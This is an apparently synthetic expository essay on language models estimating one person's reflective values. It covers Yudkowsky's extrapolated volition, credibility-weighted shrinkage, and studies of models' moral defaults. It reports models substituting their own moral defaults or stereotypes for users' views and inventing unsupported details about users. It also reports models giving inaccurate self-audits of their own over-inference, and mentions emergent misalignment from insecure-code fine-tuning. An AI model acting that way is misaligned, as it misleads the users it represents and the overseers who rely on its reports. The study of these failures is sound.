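# When a language model fills in a person's reflective values with its own moral defaults

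## What it means to extrapolate one person's values

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would value if they started from their current values and had better information and time to reflect. People often estimate one another's extrapolated values, mostly in small matters. For example, a daughter settling her late father's affairs might ask herself what he would have thought about a debt he never knew about. A language model can also produce such an estimate if someone tells it what they know about the person and asks what the person would think after learning more and thinking for longer. The model nearly always answers, but it is hard to establish whether the answer has much to do with the person, partly because it is unclear what the question means.

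### Fred and the diamond

The best-known version of the idea in writing about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a far more capable AI ought to aim for. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what Fred wants in the sense that matters to anyone trying to help him.

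Yudkowsky offers four descriptions of what goes wrong if a helper hands Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably wish he had picked the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. He would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions support choosing box B here, but on a moral question they can support different choices. For example, a man may never regret breaking a promise, even if some argument would have stopped him had he heard it in time.

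Fred's boxes involve only missing knowledge, which is just part of what reflection supplies. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later write-up of the idea, lists three directions in which one can extrapolate a single mind: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. As an example of the second, it describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. For the third, it describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believing the motive to be kindness, but who would stop on seeing how much of it was bitterness toward people who wear them.

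In Yudkowsky's hard case, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he hopes, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This reasoning relies on a belief and a hope that Fred already has, rather than on the extrapolator's opinion of murder, as "starting from what they value now" requires.

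Yudkowsky also gives rough measures of how far an extrapolation goes. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. It is zero for the person's actual decision, short if they would readily agree after an explanation, medium if they would first need long education and argument, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. *Muddle* is self-contradiction in what the person wants, and *spread* is unpredictability. In an extreme example, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred would need years of teaching before he could write any code, and what he wrote would depend on how those years went. "Fred's reflective answer" may then be a range of answers rather than a single one.

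Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so one needs a procedure that takes in knowledge about the person, along with other knowledge such as which box holds the diamond, and outputs an interpretation of what the person would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic and describes how it works only as "something complicated". He warns that the label guarantees nothing, since one could give the same name to a process that models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. A language model answering questions about Fred's reflective views is one candidate for this procedure, and the same warning applies to it.

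The title of the essay refers to a further proposal, separate from the account of Fred. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humankind and act where the results strongly agree; "coherent" refers to that agreement. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone agrees that a runaway machine should not turn them into paperclips, but people still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Extrapolating one person's values does concern preferences like pizza toppings, so objections to the combined proposal don't necessarily apply to the individual one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that a society has one hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and it may be right without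 affecting the account of Fred. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a companion to the Arbital entry, defends a different and stronger claim, that asking what is right is the same as asking what such an extrapolation would yield. We can ask what Fred would value on reflection without accepting that claim or deciding what authority, if any, idealised desires have.

### What goes in and what comes out

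To extrapolate a person's values with a language model, someone first assembles a record, which is everything the model receives about that person, such as answers, conversations, past choices and demographic facts. They then ask the model what the person would think on reflection, and it returns text or a rating. Researchers have built several related procedures, which differ considerably in what they give the model and what they ask it for.

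Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave a language model only thirteen demographic facts, such as party, age, income and state, about each of 526 American voters. The model was then given a balanced policy briefing and rated statements from 0 to 10. The voters had taken part in a 2019 deliberative poll, in which people fill in a questionnaire, receive balanced material, deliberate, and fill in the questionnaire again, so their own later ratings exist for comparison.

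A second design estimates a person's interests. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had a model write biographies of a hundred fictional voters and tested two conditions on each. In the "delegate" condition, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. In the "trustee" condition, it estimated how much a yes and a no would each benefit the voter. In one version, the model scored both options from 0 to 100 for each of six successive five-year periods. The researchers then added up each option's scores, discounting later periods by an adjustable amount, and used the option with the higher total as the vote. They connect this to Yudkowsky's idea, but only loosely, since a policy can serve someone's interests for thirty years and still be one that the same person, fully informed, would vote against on principle.

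*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) has the fullest records of the three. Forty-six adults spent about an hour typing answers to an AI interviewer about their priorities, fears, compromises and sense of meaning. Each then answered 25 dilemmas, and a model tried to predict those answers from the transcript. The study covers only the easier half of the task, because it concerns people's present choices and involves no reflection.

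Even the easier half ran into gaps, which are moral questions that the person's record does not settle. An hour of conversation leaves many of them. The model made 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of these, an auditor, a language model from another company, found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The auditor knew the right answers, which might have biased it, so Su and colleagues also ran an audit that withheld them. This audit covered all 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma. It found relevant evidence in 52% of them, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only nine pairings. The sample is small and no human checked either audit, but a second model labelled the same material and found slightly less evidence than the first.

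When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's proposed AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer instead of guessing. The interview study, like most uses of a language model, required an answer. The model was instructed not to make up a conclusion and could label its confidence "cannot determine", but it still had to choose an option. Only 19 of its 453 wrong predictions lacked a supporting quotation from the interview.

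### Ana and Ben

If the record does not settle the question and the model answers anyway, something else has filled the gap. An example with invented people and figures helps distinguish the possibilities.

The question is how permissible it is, from 0 (never) to 10 (entirely), to break a promise to someone now dead in order to help the living. Neither Ana nor Ben has ever answered it. Ana's record shows that she drives a long way every spring to tend a grave because she told her grandmother she would, and that she once said the dead cannot release you from a promise. Ben's record shows that he sold a watch he had promised his late uncle to keep, used the money for a neighbour's rent, and says he would do it again. A careful reader of the two records would put Ana's reflective answer at about 2 and Ben's at about 8. The population average is 5. The model answers 7 when given no information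 about any person.

Each figure comes from a source a model could use. The 2 and the 8 come from **the person's own evidence**, which is indirect but about them. The 5 comes from **regularities among people**, which include averages and patterns such as "people who keep this sort of promise tend to keep that sort". The 7 is the **model default**, the answer a model gives to a moral question when told nothing about any person.

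The population average and the model default are easy to confuse because a researcher can approximate either by leaving the person out of the prompt. Fulay and colleagues gave each model no voter profile and asked it to explain whether a policy would be beneficial, then vote yes or no. That probes the model's own stance. Su and colleagues asked their model to answer "as an ordinary respondent", which calls for a guess about people in general, though the model default may influence that guess to an unknown degree. A model could answer 7 to the first kind of prompt and 5 to the second.

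Substitution is filling a gap with the model's default and presenting the result as the person's own reflective view. The model gives Ana a 7, perhaps with a paragraph explaining that on reflection she would see that the living can still suffer and the dead cannot. The argument may be decent, but nothing in her record suggests that it would move her. Arbital's list of ways not to help someone with confused pizza preferences includes a similar mistake, which is serving them your own favourite topping when it is the one they like least.

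Ben also gets a 7, which looks like a success. Substitution misses the answer Ana's records point to by 5, and Ben's by only 1. Giving both of them the population average would miss each by 3. The mean error is 3 either way, so an overall accuracy score would be the same for both policies, even though substitution puts most of the error on Ana, who disagrees with the model.

The opposite failure is echoing, in which the model repeats the person's present views instead of extrapolating them. For example, it might restate Ana's remark about the dead at greater length and present it as the conclusion of a reflection that introduced no new fact or argument. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance from her present views is zero. The delegate condition of Fulay and colleagues comes close to echoing by design, which is fine for predicting a vote but not for finding out what Ana would think after reflection.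 Echoing is hard to detect from a rating alone, because reflection might leave Ana's view unchanged, and then an echo and a true extrapolation would produce the same rating.

Stereotyping fills the gap with the view typical of the person's demographic group. Suppose Ana is seventy and goes to church. A stereotyping model gives her whatever view it associates with seventy-year-old churchgoers. Unlike substitution, this uses something about Ana, so she and Ben might well get different answers. But she would get the same answer as every other churchgoer her age, including those who sold the watch. The failure appears in digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person after receiving that person's record. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, found that twins exaggerated the link between being conservative and opposing price regulation.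 Wali and Tayyab likewise attribute their models' errors to an internal stereotype of the voter. The models received only thirteen demographic facts about each voter, so it is hard to see what else about the voter they could have used.

Real outputs will often be mixtures. If the model gives Ana a 4, the estimate may have moved two-thirds of the way from her own evidence toward the population average, or two-fifths of the way toward the model default, and we can't tell which from the 4 alone. Shrinkage is any such pull away from a person's evidence toward a starting assumption. An answer is person-specific to the extent that another person's record would have produced a different one. The swap test checks this by replacing Ana's record with Ben's and measuring how much the output, or its accuracy, changes. Under pure substitution, the model returns 7 both times.

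A swap can show that the model used Ana's record, but not that 2 is right. With Fred, somebody could open the boxes. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) is about right that one can check the factual accuracy an extrapolation presupposes against the world today, but cannot check its output that way. If the model is wrong about what became of the neighbour's rent, a person can find out. Nobody can look up Ana's reflective view, because she has not done the reflecting, and the 2 is only an inference from her record. Asking her now yields her present opinion. Briefing her and asking again, as the organisers of the 2019 poll did with their voters, gets closer, but one briefing is still far short of every relevant fact and argument and the time to weigh them.

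## How a model fills what the record leaves open

Ana's 4 was ambiguous because an estimate that mixes evidence with an assumption doesn't show what the assumption was or how much weight it had. Insurers have long had to choose that weight when they price a policy for someone they know little about. Their formula also helps describe what happens when a language model answers a moral question that a person's record does not settle.

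### Mixing evidence with a starting assumption

An insurer pricing one driver's policy knows that driver's past claims and the average for similar drivers. A few years of claims are weak evidence, because accidents are partly luck, while the average ignores whatever is particular to this driver. So the insurer mixes them:

estimate = w × (the person's evidence) + (1 − w) × (starting assumption)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, a study note for trainee actuaries, derives it as:

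w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Applied to Ana, the symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of separate pieces of evidence in her record that bear on the question.
- σ² is the variance within one person, meaning how widely single pieces of evidence scatter around that person's real view. If people often visit graves out of habit, one visit is poor evidence about promises, and σ² is large.
- τ² is the variance between people, meaning how widely their real views spread around the average view.

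The formula comes from weighting two estimates, each in inverse proportion to its variance. The average of n pieces of evidence has variance σ²/n, and the population average, used as a guess about someone picked at random, has variance τ². The starting assumption therefore carries as much weight as σ²/τ² pieces of evidence.

Suppose σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, so the starting assumption carries as much weight as four pieces of evidence. If Ana's record also contains four, then w = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Her evidence by itself points to 2, and the model default is 7, so the estimate for her is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. The table gives the same calculation for Ben, whose evidence points to 8, and for other starting points and amounts of evidence.

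| Starting assumption | n | w | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model default (7) | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Population average (5) | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Model default (7) | 16 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 |

The default shifts the model's estimate most for the person furthest from it. With four pieces of evidence, it pulls the estimate for Ana 2.5 points away from her own evidence, and the estimate for Ben only 0.5. Starting from the population average instead pulls each estimate 1.5 points toward the middle. Either way, the distance between Ana and Ben falls from 6 points to 3. The direction of the errors can show which starting assumption the model used, and a later section describes a test based on this.

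If nothing in the record bears on the question, then n = 0 and w = 0, so the estimate equals the starting assumption. If that assumption is the model's default, the default is substituted entirely for the person's own values.

The pull can make estimates more accurate. Dean shows that this weight gives the smallest average squared error of any such mixture, provided that the starting assumption is the true population average and the variances are right. With the figures above and four pieces of evidence, starting from the true average of 5 gives an average squared error of 0.5 across the population, while using each person's evidence alone gives 1.0. Starting from 7 gives 1.5, because half the weight rests on a number that is 2 too high, which adds a bias of 1 to every estimate. So a model that shrinks its estimates toward its own moral opinion can do worse than one that doesn't shrink them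 at all, even if it uses this weight.

In theory, more evidence reduces the damage. Sixteen pieces lower Ana's figure from 4.5 to 3.0, but this calculation assumes that the model gives each piece its full weight.

### How language models weigh evidence

The formula is an analogy for what a language model does. The model reads the record and the question and produces text; nobody programs a 7, a count of evidence or a w into it. The analogy is useful because the outputs often look like the result of such a mixture. Peng and colleagues, for example, describe the answers of digital twins as "shrunk" toward the base model. But the weight a model effectively gives to evidence can be far from the right one.

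Coin tosses allow a precise check because the right weight is known. Someone with no prior opinion about a coin, who then sees k heads in n tosses, should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the insurer's formula with a starting assumption of one half, weighted as two tosses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a sentence stating the totals. They then added sixteen new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to work out how many tosses' weight it gave the earlier results. That weight should be 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer than the smallest.

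This result matters in practice because many systems replace a long conversation with a short memory summary. According to Li and colleagues, a model does not update on the summary as it would on the full record, and the error can go in either direction, so no fixed correction would repair it. If a model gave Ana's sixteen pieces of evidence the weight of five, w would be 5/9, and its estimate for her would be about 4.2 rather than 3.0.

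Three of the models weighed the coin tosses about correctly when they reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote out the counts and added the new tosses to the old, and the 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67. Two current proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came out near 64 for both forms. It is hard to see how to apply this method to Ana's record, because it has no agreed unit to count. Her yearly drive to the grave might be one piece of evidence or thirty, and her remark about the dead might be a separate piece or just her explanation of the drive.

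Other experiments find different errors. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found that models systematically discount older evidence, which would matter if Ana's most telling remark came early in a long record. In *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models adjusted too little to the evidence, while larger ones could adjust too much when it was lopsided. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when a person's earlier answers are in the prompt, the model's beliefs about that person are often inconsistent with those answers.

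Training can improve how a model weighs evidence about a person. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The model sees which flight the user wanted after each of five rounds. An untrained model agreed with an ideal statistical reasoner at close to the chance rate of one in three. Training on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the ideal reasoner's recommendations raised it to 84%, even though that reasoner is sometimes wrong about the user. Apparently it helps to learn from good guesses made under uncertainty, rather than only from the right answers. Researchers can build the ideal reasoner for flights because they decided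 in advance what form the preferences take, but nobody has one for reflective moral views.

### Why more data cannot settle everything

If Ana's record grew without limit and the model weighed it perfectly, w would approach 1 and the starting assumption would drop out. But the formula takes the 2 as given, and somebody has to infer it from a long drive and a remark about the dead. That requires judging which parts of Ana's behaviour express her values and which are mistakes.

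Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot supply this judgment. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases, lapses and errors of reasoning. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). They showed that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner that produces π from R. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

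Ben sold his uncle's watch to pay a neighbour's rent. Perhaps he wants to help the living and acts on that perfectly. Perhaps he wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Or perhaps he wants above all to keep his promises but reliably does the opposite. All three accounts fit everything Ben has done, including his saying that he would do it again. Yet if we correct his errors and ask what he would think on reflection, the first account puts him near 8 and the third near 0. Watching him longer wouldn't show which account is right, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation.

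Preferring the simplest account doesn't reliably identify a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and they show that in any reasonable programming language the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity can't separate a sensible account from its exact opposite. They argue only informally that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones, but the reversal is enough to make simplicity an unreliable guide here.

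People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. Yudkowsky makes one when he discusses Fred's plan to kill Steve and gives Fred's belief about killing more authority than his hatred. When a language model extrapolates someone's values, it supplies any of these assumptions that the person asking has not spelled out.

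A model that has learned from human writing will rarely suggest that Ben secretly wants the opposite of everything he does. Problems arise where sensible people disagree about what counts as an error, which is common in moral questions. They might disagree, for example, about whether Ana's loyalty to her grandmother is a commitment or guilt that would fade if she reflected on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They infer that any division of a person into wants and errors also contains information about the culture and personality of whoever made it.

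So the model's moral views can affect the estimate even when w = 1. If the model interprets the grave visits as guilt, it might take Ana's evidence to point to 6 rather than 2, and every further visit would make it more confident in 6. A larger n reduces the effect of noise in the evidence but doesn't correct a consistent misreading.

Ana's record includes her own words, and believing them is usually sensible, but it still requires an assumption. In the theorem's terms, speech is one more kind of behaviour, and people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A model that takes every statement as final will also do no more than repeat what it was told.

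### Inventing details about a user

The theorem concerns how a model reads the evidence it has. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested what models do when they have very little. They gave each of 150 fictional users a profile of fifteen attributes, but showed twelve models only three facts per user. One user is a software engineer who went rock climbing at the weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home.

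A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about users from the responses and classified each by whether it restated a given fact, extended one by a single common-sense step, rested on a stereotype, or had no support. Sun and colleagues call the last two classes *over-inference*. It made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims, with an average of 41.6%. Overall, 31.1% of claims had no support and 10.5% rested on stereotypes.

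The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for the birthday gift, where climbing gear is a plausible choice for a climber, and 58% for the description of the home, which the models had no information about. They filled the home with warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants. In the letters of recommendation, 40% of claims were inventions and only 8% were stereotypes, probably because such letters need achievements and the models had none to report. Describing someone's reflective moral view seems more like describing their home than choosing a gift, because it also calls for a full answer about something the person may never have mentioned.

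These figures need some discounting, because an over-inference is an unsupported claim, which may still be true. The tasks were also hard to complete without inventing details, and the researchers counted claims that the request presupposed, such as a user's plan to travel when the task was to write an itinerary. One human annotator checked 400 of the labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. None of the claims concerned moral views, and the study did not test whether the invented details would have been the same for any user, though the plants and the warm lighting sound as if they would.

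Sun and colleagues had each model audit its own responses using the same four classes. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13%, but had the most according to the judge, 49%. Kimi K2.5 reported the most, 58%, while the judge found 43%. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more according to the judge. With only twelve models, the uncertainty interval runs from −0.90 to just above zero, so we can't be sure the relationship is negative. But there is no sign of the strong positive correlation that would make self-reports useful for choosing a model.

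Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they apply the labels. A lenient model labels nearly all its guesses reasonable, so leniency rather than care explains its low self-reported rate. The audits were more informative within one model, where strictness stays roughly constant. Given one of a model's responses with a high judged rate and one with a low rate, the model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model's report that its account of Ana is well grounded might help to rank that account against its others, but it is little help in judging how much of the account came from her record.

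A model's guesses about a person can also end up being used as evidence. In a small pilot with two users, each model kept a written memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and it dropped almost none. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions encouraged accumulation by telling models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the models also kept entries that later messages did contradict. If a system later treats such a memory as part of the person's record, the model's own guesses will raise n and make it more confident in an answer it partly supplied.

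### Learning the principle or the surface feature

A model can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. Ana's drives to the grave fit both a principle about promises and a fondness for family rituals. The explanation the model learns determines what it will predict when a promise to the dead involves no ritual, such as a promise to burn a friend's letters.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of choice directly in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed models a series of decisions in which a user always preferred an option with one moral value and one superficial feature over an option with a different value and the opposite feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The test question then swapped the features, so the model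 had to predict whether the user would prefer a harm-avoiding tool that never changes or an error-correcting tool that adapts.

Across nine models, the prediction followed the moral value 30% of the time, and every model fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The number of examples made almost no difference, with 31% for the shortest series and 30% for forty examples, as expected when every example fits both explanations equally well. As with Ben's watch, the prediction then depends on the model's own tendencies, and these models' predictions tended to follow the surface feature.

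Telling the models to generalise from the deeper value raised the rate to only 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features. Written reasoning had restored the proper weight of the evidence in the coin-toss task, but in that task it was clear what to count.

The benchmark is deliberately hard. In real records, a value and a surface feature rarely coincide every time, and predicting from the feature is sometimes right, since people do sometimes choose a tool for its manner. In a related check, human participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so that figure doesn't measure how well people would infer the value on their own. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, and current models may do better.

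If they don't, a model that has learned only that Ana likes family rituals will find little in her record that bears on burning a friend's letters, even though the relevant evidence is there. For the model, n is then close to zero, and its answer will come mostly from its starting assumption.

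## The model's moral defaults and the pull toward them

When a model extracts little information from Ana's record, its answer depends mostly on its default, the answer it would have given if nobody had mentioned her. Researchers have often measured these defaults but have rarely measured how strongly they pull on answers about a particular person. The most direct attempt is the voting study by Fulay and colleagues, and its results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

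### Where the defaults come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. People argue about promises, debts and duties throughout that text, and some positions come up far more often than others, so the model acquires moral leanings along with grammar and facts. Developers then usually have human raters compare pairs of responses, and train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If raters like answers that stay calm and consider everyone's feelings, the model will tend to answer questions about Ana that way too.

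Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, mention that models can pick up stereotypes from training text and the trainers' own values from ratings. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of models' advice, suggests that training on ratings also encourages reassurance, hedging and the avoidance of harm, though it calls this only a plausible contributor.

Some developers supplement human ratings with written principles. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has the model use a written document to criticise and revise its own responses during training.

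Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much each stage contributes, because that would require versions of a model that differ in only one stage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has a partial comparison, which shows that training can change a model's moral defaults even when nobody intends it to. The researchers gave several models a standard questionnaire on five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Without a persona to play, the models rated harm and fairness above authority and purity, which matches the liberal lean found in earlier studies. The researchers then trained the models further on insecure computer code, which is unrelated to the questionnaire. Most of the profiles became flatter because the ratings for the less favoured concerns rose toward the top of the scale.

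### What developers ask of their models

Written principles could in theory counteract substitution by giving a user's values priority over the model's own. Two leading developers have published documents that partly do this.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. But it should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, and a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they "would endorse" it "on reflection". Whether they would is a question about extrapolated values, and a model that follows the constitution has to answer it in ordinary conversations, usually with little information about the user.

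The constitution addresses the risk that Claude will impose "its own notion of what is good for different individuals" by having it draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom", such as the common view that flattery is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. In Ana's example, this would replace the model's 7 with something nearer the population's 5. That may well be a better starting assumption, but it is still an assumption, because what people have learned in general contains no evidence about Ana.

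OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" about how to behave when the user or developer has not stated a preference. Users can override most defaults. OpenAI does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that begins with ethical questions counts as a violation. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Spec, it wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

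A person can override a default only if they can state a preference. The tobacco entrepreneur can, but Ana can state only her present view. If her record leaves the question open, she has no stated preference to override the default, and the model has to rely on its best guess. It could give Ana a 7 and still be following the Spec.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents intend, and users cannot easily tell when this happens. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped personalise agents that would represent their preferences. Several said it was important that the agent serve them and not, for example, an energy supplier. The study concludes that personalisation made the agents appear to represent the user, while training data and developers' decisions still guided them in important ways.

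### What the defaults look like

The largest comparison of models' reasons with people's reasons uses disputes from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 of these dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. One user, for example, had two children and declined to pay for a brother's graduate degree despite being able to afford it. Each judgment consists of a verdict and a reason. The researchers used a model to rewrite the posts without signs of the forum, then had each of ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

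The models agreed with people when nearly everyone gave the same verdict, but matched human judgments less closely as people became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable differed between a GPT model and people by about 34 percentage points on average, often because the model gave the same verdict nearly every time.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values and found that the ten most frequent made up 81.6% of mentions for the models and 35.2% for people. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy, the most frequent value for both groups, accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

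A narrow range of reasons matters when someone asks a model to extrapolate the values of many different people, because the model then has to stand in for a crowd. The narrowness is not a fault in itself. The study compares each model with a crowd, and one person who judged the same dispute 32 times would also repeat themselves. Telling the models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender did not bring their verdicts closer to people's than the best models' verdicts were without such instructions.

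Different companies' models also share many priorities. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or achievement. A model's or person's profile records how often they chose each value. Across five American and five Chinese models, the correlation between any two profiles was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

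Some of the human variation is noise, because each of the 47 people answered only about 110 questions. Correlations between profiles are also a poor guide to individual verdicts, and *Recognition Without Authorization* cites earlier work in which models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas. Still, someone who switches to another company's model is unlikely to get a very different set of priorities.

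Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' average profile and the human average. This seems to conflict with *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. It found that most models were further from even the most similar national group than any two national groups were from each other. The two studies used different samples, questions and measures. A correlation depends on which values someone favours, but not on how strongly they favour them. Both results could be correct if models rank values roughly as the average person does but have much stronger preferences, which would also fit the repetitive reasons in the Reddit study.

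If so, the default would be a fair guess at a typical person's priorities but a poor guess at an unusual person's. It would also tend to overstate slight preferences that most people share.

Models' preferences also depend on how researchers elicit them. Huang and colleagues gave the models a standard values questionnaire, and the answers correlated only 0.32 on average with the values the models chose in the scenarios. For people, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.41. On the questionnaire, models ranked benevolence near the top. But when Chen and colleagues had three models choose between two options in 5,728 real dilemmas, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, all three favoured growth and exploration over benevolence and connection. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, and Chen and colleagues included no human choices for comparison. Even so, a questionnaire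 would be a poor guide to what a model will assume about Ana's promise, and one would have to ask the model about the promise directly.

Newer models also seem to favor one side of a moral dilemma more consistently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and posed each dilemma 60 times in varied formats. Models available in 2023 had often split their answers fairly evenly on such questions. In the new tests, 19 of the 22 usually chose the action that kept the rule, and for most developers, newer releases did so more consistently than older ones.

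The models did respond to circumstances. Stressing the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering, or replacing strangers with the chooser's own family typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Most models responded most to consequences, but in a small survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect and consequences the smallest. These experiments varied the situation but didn't specify whose values were at stake, so they can't show how far a record like Ana's would move a model. Still, unless the record changes its answer, a model that answers the same way nearly every time will also fill the same gap in the same way for nearly everyone. The direction of the model's pull is also hard to guess. The 7 in Ana's example is invented, and a model that favors rules this strongly might lean toward keeping the promise.

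### Delegates and trustees

Measuring the pull of a default requires the model's own answer to a question, its prediction of a particular person's current answer, and its answer when it has to use judgment on that person's behalf. Fulay and colleagues collected all three for a hundred fictional American voters.

GPT-4o invented the voters by producing a hundred sets of demographic facts and then writing a biography for each. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One voter, Carlos, is a Democrat who manages people at a technology firm, volunteers through his church and lives with his younger brother.

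The voters considered fifteen policies. Ten were contested, meaning that experts have no settled view on them. These included the minimum wage, abortion, universal healthcare and immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were cutting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, fluoridating water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy also appeared in a reversed wording. For example, "we should increase the amount of immigration" had a counterpart about limiting or reducing it.

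To get the **default vote**, Fulay and colleagues asked the model whether the policy would benefit "society as a whole", without describing a voter. The defaults leaned liberal on the contested policies. All four models voted for universal healthcare, more immigration and a state pension for everyone over 65.

For the delegate vote, the researchers phrased the prediction request in five ways, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

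For the **trustee vote**, the model scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would each be for the voter. One set of prompts asked for the six five-year scores described earlier, and the researchers combined them as follows:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ is the score for years 25 to 30. If α is 1, all six periods count equally. If α is 0.5, the last period counts 1/32 as much as the first.

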